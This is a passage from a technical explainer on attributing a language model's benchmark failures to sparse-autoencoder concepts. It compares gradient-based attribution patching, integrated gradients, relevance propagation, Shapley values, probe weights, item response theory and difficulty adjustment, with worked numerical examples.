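The dot product g·d is the slope of the loss in the concept's direction. Mean ablation replaces the amount of the direction in the state, a·d, with the amount in the average state ā, which is ā·d. The distance moved is therefore s = −(a − ā)·d, and substituting it gives the estimated change in loss:

δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Suppose g·d = −0.5 and (a − ā)·d = 3. Each additional unit of the concept lowers the loss by 0.5, and this state contains three units more than average. Then δ = −(−0.5)(3) = 1.5, so removing the excess should raise the loss by about 1.5, making the completion about 4.5 times less likely (a fall from 60% to 13%, for example). If the slope were +0.5, δ would be −1.5 and removing the excess would make the completion more likely.

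For simplicity, this version skips the SAE's encoder and uses a·d where the ablation formula used the activation h. A concept that the encoder set to zero may still have a nonzero a·d, because the directions of active concepts point partly the same way. With the SAE's own activations, the estimate for zero ablation is δ = −(g·d)h, which is zero for every inactive concept. GradSAE uses this product with the sign reversed, since it measures how much a concept contributes to the answer's logit.

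One backward pass yields g, which can be used for every concept in the layer because each direction then needs only a dot product. With a precomputed average, each item needs one forward and one backward pass, so the benchmark of 1,000 items needs 1,000 of each instead of 2 million runs. A comparison with another prompt needs a second forward pass per item.

Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate for most SAE concepts in Pythia-70M, a very small model, but too low in the earliest layers. In four larger pairings of models and SAEs, Guo and colleagues report that gradients correctly predicted the sign of the effect for 91–97% of the single-concept ablations whose effect was nonzero.

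### What could change the answer and what did

The slope g·d measures how much the output would respond to more of the concept, and the amount (a − ā)·d measures how much of the concept was there. Each of these two factors in δ is sometimes used alone as a measure of saliency.

A concept with a slope of −2 and an average amount has δ = 0. It contributed nothing unusual to this answer, but adding one unit of it would lower the loss by about 2. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend the gradient alone for finding concepts to steer with, and the product for finding concepts that caused a completion. The gradient can also reveal an inactive concept that would have helped, whereas zero ablation always gives such a concept a weight of zero.

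A concept can also be highly active on an item but have no slope. For example, a "question mark" concept may be active in every question without favouring any answer. Activation weighting gives it full weight even though its causal weight is near zero. Shu and colleagues compared the two weightings on questions about short passages. Masking the concepts with the largest products of activation and slope damaged the model's correct answers far more than masking the most active concepts.

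### Where the estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the slope at the current state holds all the way to the replacement value. It can be far off for a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. At an input of 8, the sigmoid's output is 0.9997 and its slope is about 0.0003. Multiplying the slope by the input predicts that setting the input to 0 would change the output by about 0.003. The true change is about 0.50, because the output falls to 0.5. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeats a simpler example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but its slope at 2 is zero, so the estimated change is also zero.

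A plateau of this kind occurs when the model is confident. If the probability of an answer is almost 1, small changes hardly affect it, so a concept that the answer depends on can get a weight near zero. The log-probability levels off in the same way because it cannot rise above zero. The margin has no such ceiling, which is another reason to prefer it. Kramár and colleagues note that a logit difference may suit attribution patching better because it is linear in the final logits. Plateaus also occur inside the model, in attention, the mechanism that lets one token draw on others. Attention weights come from a softmax, which flattens out when one token receives nearly all the attention.

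Kramár and colleagues describe a second failure, in which two large effects nearly cancel. Suppose a concept changes the output by +5 directly and by −4.5 indirectly, through later layers, for a total of +0.5. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −4.95, the estimated total is +0.05, a tenth of the true value.

The size of these errors varies widely. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimates with exact patching of attention heads and neurons in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 7% of the range of true effects in Gemma 2 2B on a task about comparing numbers, and 69% in Pythia-410M on factual questions. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. Zhang and Wang trace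 most of the error to the layers after the component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so examining the component alone does little to identify a bad estimate.

### Integrated gradients and second-order corrections

Integrated gradients measures the slope at several points between the replacement value and the actual value, averages the slopes, and multiplies by the distance. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to explain a prediction in terms of its inputs, typically starting from a black image or a zero word vector. Its main attraction is completeness, which means that with enough points, the attributions add up to the difference in output between the two ends of the path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan also claimed that only this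 method meets their conditions. Other researchers have since found counterexamples, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

Zhang and Wang's correction instead adds a second-order term for how the slope changes along the path. If one correction isn't enough, their method divides the path into steps and corrects each one. Applying all these methods to the sigmoid gives the following results.

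| Method | Computation for one concept | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | One forward pass | 0.500 |
| Slope times input | A share of one backward pass | 0.003 |
| Integrated gradients, midpoints of ten equal steps | Ten forward and ten backward passes | 0.500 |
| Second-order correction, one step | One forward and two backward passes | 0.013 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | Five forward and ten backward passes | 0.476 |

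The result depends on the choice of points. Marks and colleagues use ten points, including the replacement value but not the actual one. On the sigmoid this gives 0.60, because it overrepresents the steep part near zero. The single second-order correction fails because the plateau has almost no curvature either.

On language models, the second-order correction helped greatly in some cases and little in others. For Llama 3.1 8B, five steps cut the error from 20% to 4% on a task about identifying which person received an object, but only from 53% to 49% on factual questions. For Pythia-410M on the first task, one step raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps brought it down to 18%.

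The table also shows that these methods take more computation than the ablation they are meant to approximate if they handle one component at a time. An analyst checking a single suspicious concept might as well run the ablation. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients with ten points would take about 25 GPU-days per task for the attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter model, and an SAE has far more concepts than a model has heads.

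Integrated gradients becomes practical when concepts share the computation. Components that do not depend on one another, such as the concepts in one layer, can move along the path together, so ten gradient calculations are enough for all of them. But each concept's result is then its share of a joint change, which can differ from the effect of removing that concept alone.

The second-order term may be more useful as a warning than as a correction. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score, and flag components that score above a threshold such as 0.3. The sigmoid at 8 scores about 4, so its estimate would be flagged even though the correction fails. On Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. Computing the score still requires a second-order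 calculation for each component.

### Changing the backward pass

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the model's output backward through the network, layer by layer, among each layer's components, using rules designed to preserve the total. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradients in attribution patching with the coefficients from this process.

LRP computes an ordinary backward pass but treats parts of the network as constants. For example, SiLU, a common activation function, multiplies its input x by a sigmoid of x. At x = −1.28, its output is −0.28 but its slope is zero, so the gradient estimate for removing the input is zero. LRP holds the sigmoid factor constant at 0.22 and multiplies it by x, which gives −0.28, the output that would be lost if the input were removed. Similar rules treat the attention weights and the divisor in each normalization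 layer as constants.

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for a pair of prompts, the same as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 prompts about who received an object. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP layers, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for their method. This gain was unusually large, and gains were generally smaller for attention outputs. In an SAE experiment on Pythia-70M, their method found sets of concepts that explained the model's behaviour about as well as those from integrated gradients, with less computation.

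LRP is fast, but its rule for attention holds the attention weights constant, so it leaves out a concept's effect on which tokens the model attends to. If a "negation" concept works mainly by directing attention to the word "not", LRP could underestimate its effect.

AtP* corrects the two failures that Kramár and colleagues identified. It handles saturated attention by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the linear estimate only for the rest of the network. This correction applies to queries and keys, the vectors that determine how much one token attends to another, and takes less compute than two additional forward passes for all of them. AtP* handles cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the results. When two effects cancel in the full estimate, blocking the path of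 one reveals the other. A 40-layer model needs 40 additional backward passes, or about half as many if the analyst reuses intermediate results.

Only the second correction applies directly to an SAE concept, because the first is for patching queries and keys themselves. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full method for a single pair of prompts. Over many prompts, cancellation tends to average out, and they consider plain attribution patching sufficient for neurons, though they did not test SAE concepts.

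### Combining estimates with exact ablations

Ablating one concept takes little compute, so an analyst can estimate every concept's effect and then check the largest estimates exactly by ablation. Kramár and colleagues recommend this check, which reliably exposes concepts whose effects were overestimated but misses important concepts with low estimates. To look for those, they patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to calculate an upper limit on the effect of any component they missed.

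*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reserves some of the ablations for a representative sample. The errors on a single prompt often have the same sign, so the median error in the sample can correct all the unchecked estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. The remaining errors were small, around 1% of the total effects. A representative sample of 32 or 64 was enough, but calculating the correction from the components with the largest estimates increased the error in eight of nine settings.

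Zhang and colleagues tested neurons and attention heads, and list sparse features as future work. Applying the procedure to an SAE would require restricting both the sample and the correction to active concepts. Under zero ablation, an inactive concept has an effect of exactly zero, so shifting every estimate by the median error would give thousands of inactive concepts a false effect.

### Attributing accuracy itself

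All of these estimates need a smooth target, but an analyst who runs real ablations can use the item scores directly. However, removing one concept seldom flips an answer. If two concepts each contribute 1.2 to the margin of 2 in the earlier example, removing either leaves a margof 0.8 and a correct answer, while removing both leaves −0.4 and a wrong answer. Removing them one at a time therefore shows no effect on the item score, although together they determine it. A real model may also have backup mechanisms that hide the loss of a single concept.

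Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by considering combinations. Let v(S) be the model's performance when only the concepts in the set S remain. The Shapley value of a concept is

φ(c) = average of [v(S with c) − v(S)]

where the average runs over all the orders in which an analyst could restore the concepts one at a time, and S contains those restored before c. In the example, v is 0 with neither concept and 1 with one or both. Whichever concept comes first gets a contribution of 1, and the other gets 0. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. The values of all the concepts add up to the total change in performance.

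This calculation doesn't require gradients, so v can be accuracy or any other measure of performance. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) applied the idea to a model's input features in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. Their method, SAGE, measures how much the features together reduce the model's average loss over a dataset and divides that reduction among them. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the same idea to the internal units of image classifiers in *Neuron Shapley*. Removing the 30 units with the highest values destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3, a large image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark.

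There are far too many orders to try them all, so both methods use a sample. Neuron Shapley also stops sampling a unit once it is clear that the unit will not be among the most important. Even so, for an SAE with 16,000 concepts, going through a single order on 1,000 items takes 16 million forward passes. Most of these passes also leave out a large part of the dictionary, which puts the model in states far from any it normally reaches. An analyst could reduce both problems by using a faster estimate to select a few dozen concepts and limiting the calculation to those.

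A Shapley value for accuracy is already a concept score that includes the grades, so it should not be used as a weight in S(c), which would count the grades twice. A negative Shapley value means that the concept's presence lowers accuracy on average, while a low S(c) means that the concept was involved in many failures.

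## Weighting by how well a concept separates failures from successes

A concept is diagnostic if its activation differs between the items a model failed and those it got right. An item is diagnostic if the model's answer to it is unusually informative about either one concept or the model's ability. With both kinds of weight, a concept can receive a low score because of something else, since concepts occur together and occur more often in hard questions.

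### Measures of association with failure

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 items right. A concept for leap years is active on five items, and the model gets all five wrong. A concept for multi-digit numbers is active on 400 items, of which the model gets 220 right. Every nonzero activation is 1. An analyst could compare the two concepts by their scores S(c), by the difference in mean activation between failures and successes, by correlation, or by a rank test, which uses only the order of the activations. The analyst could also use a probe, a small model (usually a linear or logistic regression) that predicts failure from activations.

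| Measure | "Leap years" | "Multi-digit numbers" |
|---|---|---|
| Concept score S(c) | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Coefficient of a one-concept linear probe for failure | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Mean activation on failures minus mean on successes | 0.017 | 0.286 |
| Correlation with failure | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Chance that a random failure has a higher activation than a random success (ties count half) | 0.508 | 0.643 |

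The concept score and the probe rank "leap years" as the worse weakness, and the other measures rank "multi-digit numbers" first. Apart from the rank test, all of them are the same covariance divided by different quantities. If p is the model's accuracy and the item scores are 0 or 1, then

Cov(a,m) = p(1 − p) × (mean activation on successes − mean activation on failures)

Dividing this covariance by p(1 − p) gives the mean difference, and dividing it by the concept's average activation gives the difference between S(c) and the overall accuracy. Dividing by the variance of the activation gives the probe coefficient, and dividing by the standard deviations of both the activation and the item scores gives the correlation. These measures therefore always have the same sign, which shows whether a concept goes with failure, and they differ only in how much weight they give rare concepts. Five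 failures on five random items would happen about once in 400 tries, so finding such a concept in a dictionary of thousands is not very surprising.

The mean difference also depends on the scale of the activations. If "leap years" activated at 20 on its five items, its mean difference would rise to 0.33 and exceed the other concept's. The only other change to its ranking would be in the size of the probe coefficient. The rank test ignores scale and resists outliers, but for a sparse concept most comparisons are ties at zero, which keeps the result close to 0.5.

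Correlation takes little computation because it needs only a few running totals per concept. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) uses it to choose concepts for steering. The method correlates each concept's activation on the generated tokens with whether the answer was right, then adds the concepts most correlated with success to the model's internal state. Using the top concept from every layer raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on MMLU from 52.2% to 55.5%. Choosing concepts by mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave 55.0%, so the choice of measure mattered little there.

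Many of the concepts Cho and colleagues found on multiple-choice benchmarks concern structured output. These may help the model format its answer as required without adding knowledge it lacked. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, steering made almost no difference. Cho and colleagues use correlation only to make a shortlist, and in one version of the method they discard any concept that doesn't improve accuracy when amplified. For Llama 3.1 8B, 24 of 31 shortlisted concepts passed this check on MMLU, but only 5 of 31 did on the harder MMLU-Pro.

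### Concepts that occur together

A concept can correlate with failure only because it tends to appear with another concept. Suppose a benchmark's 210 items divide as follows.

| Active concepts | Items | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| A only | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| B only | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Both | 90 | 36 | 40% |

The model correctly answers 44 of the 100 items with A (44%) and 84 of the 110 without it (76%). A looks like a serious weakness only because B is active on 90% of the items with A and 9% of the items without it. Accuracy is 80% on items without B and 40% on items with B, whether or not A is active, so A makes no difference once B is held fixed.

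The size of the false effect follows from a standard result about regressions that leave out a relevant variable:

apparent effect of A = effect of A with B fixed + effect of B × difference in how often B is present

Here this is 0 + (−0.40) × (0.90 − 0.09), or −0.32, which is exactly the gap between 44% and 76%.

None of the measures in the previous table would reveal the problem if applied to one concept at a time. The concept scores are 0.44 for A and 0.40 for B, and the correlations with failure are 0.33 for A and 0.41 for B. An analyst who read the two labels would probably report two weaknesses.

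Regressing the item scores on both concepts gives the right answer, with a coefficient of −0.40 for B and zero for A. However, only the 20 items on which just one concept is active help separate their effects. Adjusting for B raises the standard error of A's effect from about 6 percentage points to about 10, so these data could not rule out a real effect of 15 points. If A and B were always active together, no amount of such data would separate their effects.

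SAEs produce many overlapping concepts, partly because one dictionary can split a subject into several directions. With 16,000 concepts and 1,000 items, an ordinary regression on all the concepts has no unique solution. A penalty on the coefficients makes the solution unique, but one that favours few nonzero coefficients may keep a somewhat arbitrary concept from a group of near-duplicates. The dictionary might also have no direction for B. Then A is the only visible sign of the weakness, and the regression cannot correct for B. Even a successful adjustment describes only how failures are distributed over ordinary prompts, which does not determine what ablating A would do.

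### A probe's coefficients and the pattern it detects

The coefficients of a many-concept probe don't reliably measure how involved each concept is, even though the regression gave A a coefficient of zero. The same problem arises when neuroscientists train a classifier on brain recordings and read its weights as a map of where the activity is. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke et al., 2013) shows that a channel can receive a large weight even though it contains none of the signal.

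In their simplest example, one channel records the signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly. The classifier therefore gives the channels equally large weights, 1 and −1, although only the first channel contains the signal.

The same can happen with concepts. Suppose one concept's activation is the sum of how confusing a date is and how formal the text is, while a "formal text" concept measures only formality. Failures depend only on the confusion, which is unrelated to formality. The best linear probe for failure subtracts formality to isolate the confusion. "Formal text", which statisticians would call a suppressor variable, then gets a large negative coefficient and appears to protect the model from errors, even though the model fails formal and informal questions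 equally often.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish the filter, which is the set of weights that extracts a signal, from the pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a linear probe with one output, the analyst can obtain the pattern by multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the inputs:

pattern ∝ Σ w

In another of their examples, two classes differ in their means on the first channel and not on the second. The variances within each class are 1.02 and 0.15, and the covariance is −0.30. The best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. This improves the classifier, whose output has a correlation of 0.92 with the correct class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. Multiplying by the covariance matrix gives

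(1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (0.42, 0)

and the second channel correctly disappears. The classifier here is linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the difference between the class means by the inverse of the covariance matrix. As *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes, converting its weights to a pattern removes suppressors completely, because the conversion cancels the inverse and leaves only the difference in means.

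For ordinary least squares, the pattern is each input's covariance with the target. An analyst who trains a probe for failure and converts its coefficients into a pattern therefore gets back the one-concept-at-a-time covariance from the start of this section, which is correct for "formal text" but misleading for A.

| Concept | Covariance with failure (pattern) | Coefficient in a probe with the other concept (filter) |
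|---|---|---|
| A, which accompanies B | Large | Zero |
| "Formal text" | Zero | Large |

The two columns measure different things, and neither is better. The pattern shows which concepts are more active when the model fails, including those that merely accompany the cause. The coefficient shows what a concept adds to a prediction that already uses the others, even if it only cancels noise. If a concept stands out on only one measure, the analyst should look for a second concept that overlaps with it.

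A probe that uses fewer concepts is easier to read, but as *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out, it can still include suppressors because it may need them to predict well. Permutation importance has the same weakness. It measures how much worse the predictions become when one input's values are shuffled, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows mathematically that it can assign importance to a suppressor whose pattern is zero.

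### Rarity weighting

If several concepts are active on a failed item, an analyst might want the failure to count most against the most specific one. Search engines similarly give less weight to words that appear in many documents, since a word that appears in every document does nothing to distinguish them. They weight each word by its inverse document frequency, ln(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n the number containing the word. For concepts, N is the number of items and n the number on which the concept is active.

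Simply multiplying all of a concept's weights by this factor has no effect on S(c), because the factor cancels. It would only change the order of a list that ranks concepts by total weight. To change S(c), the analyst has to divide each item among its active concepts. With r(c) = ln(N/n), the weight becomes

w(c,i) = r(c)·a(c,i) / Σ r(c′)·a(c′,i)

where the sum runs over all the concepts active on the item.

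Suppose a "question mark" concept is active on all 1,000 items in a dataset, "dates" on 100, and "calendar reform" on 10. Their rarity factors are 0, 2.3 and 4.6. On an item where all three have an activation of 1, "question mark" gets no weight, "dates" gets a third and "calendar reform" gets two thirds. On an item with only the first two, "dates" gets the full weight. The score for "dates" therefore depends mostly on items that are about dates and nothing more specific.

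Rarity weighting does not solve the problem of co-occurring concepts. In the example with A and B, both concepts are active on 100 items, so they share each of their 90 common items equally. A's score rises only from 0.44 to 0.47, and B's stays at 0.40. Rarity weights do not depend on the item scores, so they cannot show which of two concepts is associated with the failures. They also give the most credit to the concepts with the least data, and a concept may be rare only because the SAE split a common subject into many narrow directions.

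### Item discrimination

Exam designers have a different idea of an informative question. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimates the ability of test-takers and the properties of questions together. In its two-parameter model, the probability that a test-taker with ability θ answers item i correctly is

P(i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(i)·(θ − b(i))))

The difficulty b(i) is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination k(i) controls how steeply the chance rises around that point. An item with a high k separates test-takers (here, language models) with ability just below b from those just above it. If k = 0, the chance of success is the same at every ability.

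To estimate one model's ability from its answers, take the logarithm of the probability of the whole set of 0/1 item scores, assuming that the answers are independent once θ is fixed. After some rearranging, this is

θ·Σ k(i)·m(i) − Σ k(i)·b(i)·m(i) − Σ ln(1 + exp(k(i)·(θ − b(i))))

The middle term does not contain θ, and the last does not contain the answers. The answers therefore affect the estimate of θ only through Σ k(i)·m(i), the sum of the discriminations of the items the model got right. This sum is a sufficient statistic for θ when the item parameters are known, so two models with the same sum get the same ability estimate even if they got different items right. For example, if four items have discriminations of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, a model that gets only the first three right gets the same ability estimate as a model that gets only the last one right.

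This sum does not include difficulty. When all the models answer the same items, the items' difficulties affect how the sum translates into an ability but not which model ranks higher. Each concept, however, covers a different selection of items, so a concept on hard items will have a lower score, and discrimination weights do not correct for this.

An analyst can multiply an item's discrimination, k(i), by an activity weight, so that a "dates" item with high discrimination counts for more than one with low discrimination. Estimating k(i) requires many models' answers to the same items, since a single run gives only one answer to each. A negative k(i) means that stronger models do worse on the item, which often indicates a wrong answer key.

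In this model, k(i) measures how closely success on an item follows general ability. An item that tests an unusual skill, on which some strong models fail and some weak ones succeed, gets a low discrimination and hardly counts. This is a serious drawback for error analysis, because saliency weighting should find such narrow weaknesses. Multidimensional versions of the theory give each model a separate ability, and each item a separate discrimination, for each skill, but estimating these for thousands of concepts would take far more models than anyone is likely to test.

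### Adjusting for difficulty

If we replace "B is active" with "the item is hard" in the table for A and B, the same numbers describe a concept A that appears mostly in hard questions but does not contribute to the errors. This is the hard-question confound, and it has the same remedies as confounding by a second concept.

Stratification compares items with and without the concept inside groups of similar difficulty, then averages over the groups. Of the 210 items, 110 are easy and 100 are hard. On items with concept A, the model's accuracy is 80% for easy items and 40% for hard ones, so its accuracy weighted by the benchmark's mix of difficulty is (110 × 0.80 + 100 × 0.40)/210, or 61%. The weighted accuracy on items without A is also 61%, so the apparent weakness disappears. Broad groups leave some confounding, because items within the hard group still vary in difficulty.

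Guo and colleagues stratify by task, answer and prompt length when they train probes to predict a model's output from a concept. They find that without this stratification, the typical probe coefficient mostly reflects differences between these groups rather than the concept's relationship with the output within a group. The drawback of such narrow groups is that they are small, with at most eleven prompts each in the evaluation data.

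Regression can adjust for several things at once, including length and language, without dividing the data into tiny groups, because it assumes a shape for each relationship. If accuracy falls slowly as items get harder and then drops sharply on the hardest ones, a linear fit will wrongly attribute part of the drop to whichever concepts are common among those items.

For activation weights, the analyst can subtract the expected item score e(i) before averaging:

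adjusted score = Σ w(c,i)·(m(i) − e(i)) / Σ w(c,i)

A score of zero means the model did as well on the concept's items as expected given their difficulty. In the example, the expected number of correct answers on A's items is 10 × 0.80 + 90 × 0.40 = 44, and the model got 44.

An analyst can take the expected score from the benchmark's difficulty ratings, if it has them, or run other models on the same items and use the share that answer correctly. Those models should not include the one under study, because its failures would lower the expected scores and so count for less. If the studied model is weaker than the others, its adjusted scores will tend to be negative everywhere. Item response theory avoids this by estimating each item's parameters from the other models and then predicting the item score for a model with the studied model's ability. A small comparison group also gives noisy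 estimates. With ten models, the estimated success rate on an item of middling difficulty has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so adjusting for it removes only part of the confounding.

Adjusting for too much can hide real weaknesses. Suppose a model has 70% accuracy overall but 40% on questions with negation, and other models of the same strength also get 40%. The adjusted score for "negation" is zero, although the model gets most of those questions wrong. After subtracting the other models' success rate, the score measures only how much worse this model does than comparable models. That might be the right measure for somebody choosing between models, but a developer trying to fix negation also needs the unadjusted score.

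Difficulty can also be part of the weakness itself. Long multiplications are hard because they contain large numbers, so adjusting for the size of the numbers would remove most of the association between a "multi-digit numbers" concept and failure. Adjusting for response length is also risky. If confusion about dates makes a model ramble, holding length fixed hides some of the effect of that confusion. A concept in an early layer may also cause errors by activating another concept in a later layer, and holding the later concept fixed would make the early one look harmless.

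### Building performance into the features

All these methods start with concepts that an SAE learned without data on how well the model performed. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) includes performance in the SAE's training data, so that the features describe where one model does better than another.

The researchers take about 80 million words of text from books, websites, code and academic papers. For each word, they combine 768 numbers that represent its meaning in context, taken from a separate language model called Longformer, with the probabilities that the two models under comparison assign to the word. They train an SAE with 3,000 features to rebuild this list of 770 numbers. Without adjustment, the SAE would largely ignore the two probabilities, so the researchers scale these up to 70% of the list's total magnitude.

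That percentage balances performance against meaning. In trials on a smaller text sample, raising it meant that the same model did better more consistently across the words in each feature, but some features grouped words that had nothing in common except a large difference in probability. At 90%, more than 60% of the features never activated, compared with 4.5% at 70%.

For each feature, the researchers collect up to 50 of the words that activate it most strongly. They first kept features for which a t-test found a significant difference between the two models' average probabilities. This test kept many features where a few large differences put one model ahead on average, even though it was not ahead on most of the words. They now require the median difference in probability to exceed 0.1, or the median ratio to exceed about 2.7. A language model then labels the remaining features and rejects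 incoherent ones, and the researchers check the labels.

The results are often very specific. Llama 2 7B's chat version predicts the text worse overall than the base model, but it does better on 17 of the 26 features, including one for "were" in phrases such as "if you were". Comparisons between Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size produced the most features, many of them about tabs and quotation marks, even though the models' overall scores are nearly equal. Some features are near-duplicates. Four of the five on which OLMo 2's 7B model beats its 13B model describe the same references to original illustrations in HTML files.

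Comparing two models on the same words removes much of the confounding from word difficulty, since a word that is hard for both produces no difference between them. For the same reason, BehaviorBox cannot find a weakness that the two models share.

The differences Tjuatja and Neubig report for each feature are probably too large, because the SAE is trained on the probabilities and they apply their thresholds to the same words. Measuring the differences on new text would be a fairer test. In a separate check, they had Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B write freely and counted eight strings that they expected one model to use more, based on the features. Six of the eight differences were significant in the predicted direction. But the words' representations come from Longformer, so a BehaviorBox feature is not a direction inside either model and cannot be ablated to see whether the errors go away.

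## Combining weights with scores, and whether frequency should count

A six-item example shows how the choice of weight changes a concept's score. Suppose a model gets the first three items right and the last three wrong. The analyst records one concept's activation on each item, then ablates the concept and measures how much the margin changes.

| Item | Item score | Activation | Change in margin when the concept is removed |
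|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | +3 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Frequency weighting counts items 1, 2, 4 and 5, of which the model got two right, so the score is 0.50. Activation weighting gives (4 + 3)/(4 + 3 + 1 + 2), or 0.70. Causal weighting with absolute values gives 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. The model's accuracy on all six items is 0.50. Compared with that, the concept looks average under frequency weighting, like a strength under activation weighting, and like a weakness under causal weighting.

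Items 1 and 4 produce most of the disagreement. Item 1 supplies 40% of the activation weight, but removing the concept there changes nothing. Item 4 has an activation of only 1, but removing the concept there has the largest effect. The score of 0.25 means that a quarter of the concept's total influence on the margin fell on items the model answered correctly. It is not the model's accuracy on questions involving the concept, which was 50%. The score also doesn't show whether the influence was good or bad, since it would still be 0.25 if removing the concept from item 4 had lowered the margin by 3.

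### Keeping help and harm apart

The obvious way to recover the direction is to leave the signs on the weights. The score is then

(−1 × 1 + 3 × 0) / (−1 + 3) = −0.5

which cannot be an accuracy. When every weight is zero or positive, a weighted average must fall between the lowest and the highest item score. Negative weights remove that guarantee, and they also make the result unstable, because opposite effects cancel in the denominator. If the change on item 4 had been +1.1, the score would be −10. If it had been +1, there would be no score at all.

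Signed effects are fine as long as nobody uses them as weights. Removing the concept raises the margin by 2 in total, or 0.33 per item, and both numbers are meaningful. But the net figure hides the concept's opposite effects on two items, so the analyst should report that it added 1 to the margin on item 2 and subtracted 3 on item 4.

The same problem comes up when researchers try to explain a model's behaviour with a subset of its components. Some attention heads consistently lower performance. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an explanation containing half the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can seem to account for everything the model does.

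They also describe how the margin can mislead. Suppose an ablation simply damages the model, so that its answer logits move closer together and every margin halves. A margin of +2 falls to +1, so the concept seems to have helped, while a margin of −2 rises to −1, so the concept seems to have done harm. Any concept whose removal causes this damage will therefore appear to help on successes and hurt on failures. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the correct and incorrect answers' logits separately. It is also useful to check whether the margin crosses zero, because flattening the logits can shrink a margin but cannot change its sign.

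Using probabilities instead of margins would create a different problem. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) argues that probability can overlook harmful components in some settings. This could happen on failed items, because if the correct answer already has a probability of 0.001, a harmful concept can't lower it by more than 0.001, however strongly it pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

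### Answers repaired and answers broken

Now suppose the original margins were +0.5 on item 2 and −2 on item 4. Removing the concept changes these to −0.5 and +1. The model loses its correct answer to item 2 and gains one on item 4, so its accuracy is 3/6 both before and after. Someone who compared only the two accuracies would conclude that the concept doesn't matter, although it decided two of the six answers.

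*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in compressed language models, which are made smaller by methods such as storing their numbers less precisely. A compressed model can have almost the same accuracy as the original even when many answers change from right to wrong, because a similar number change from wrong to right. The paper calls these changes flips and recommends reporting the percentage of answers that flip.

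The number of flips depends on the original margins as well as the changes in margin. If the original margin on item 2 had been +5, removing the concept would have reduced it to +4 and the answer would not have changed. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) states that, under compression, the density of margins near zero determines how many decisions change. The same concept will flip more answers on a benchmark where the model's margins are often near zero, so the analyst should store each item's original margin along with the change.

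Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) provide a real counterpart to the six items in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*. They edited one SAE concept at a time in two small Gemma 3 models answering multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. Each edit set the concept to zero, set it to an average value, or raised it by one of three amounts. The table gives the results for the concepts they had selected as likely causes of the model's answers.

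| Where they edited the concept | Edits | Average change in margin | Average absolute change | Answers repaired | Answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the question | 21,110 | +0.002 | 0.158 | 16 | 17 |
| In the answer options | 20,170 | −0.005 | 0.216 | 19 | 19 |

The signed averages are close to zero, but the absolute averages are not. Repairs and breakages nearly cancel out, and together they occurred in only 0.17% of the edits, so accuracy would barely change.

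Some of this cancellation comes from the design. The averages combine many concepts, and they mix edits that lower a concept with edits that raise it, so even a concept with a consistent effect would produce changes of opposite sign. The averages therefore don't prove that individual concepts have mixed effects.

Comparing different versions of the same question gives better evidence on that point. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues reordered the answer options or changed the prompt format, the direction of an effect did not reliably stay the same. The selected concepts were not detectably more consistent than randomly chosen ones. An analyst who wants to say that a concept helps on an item should probably test several versions of the item first.

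### How many items a score depends on

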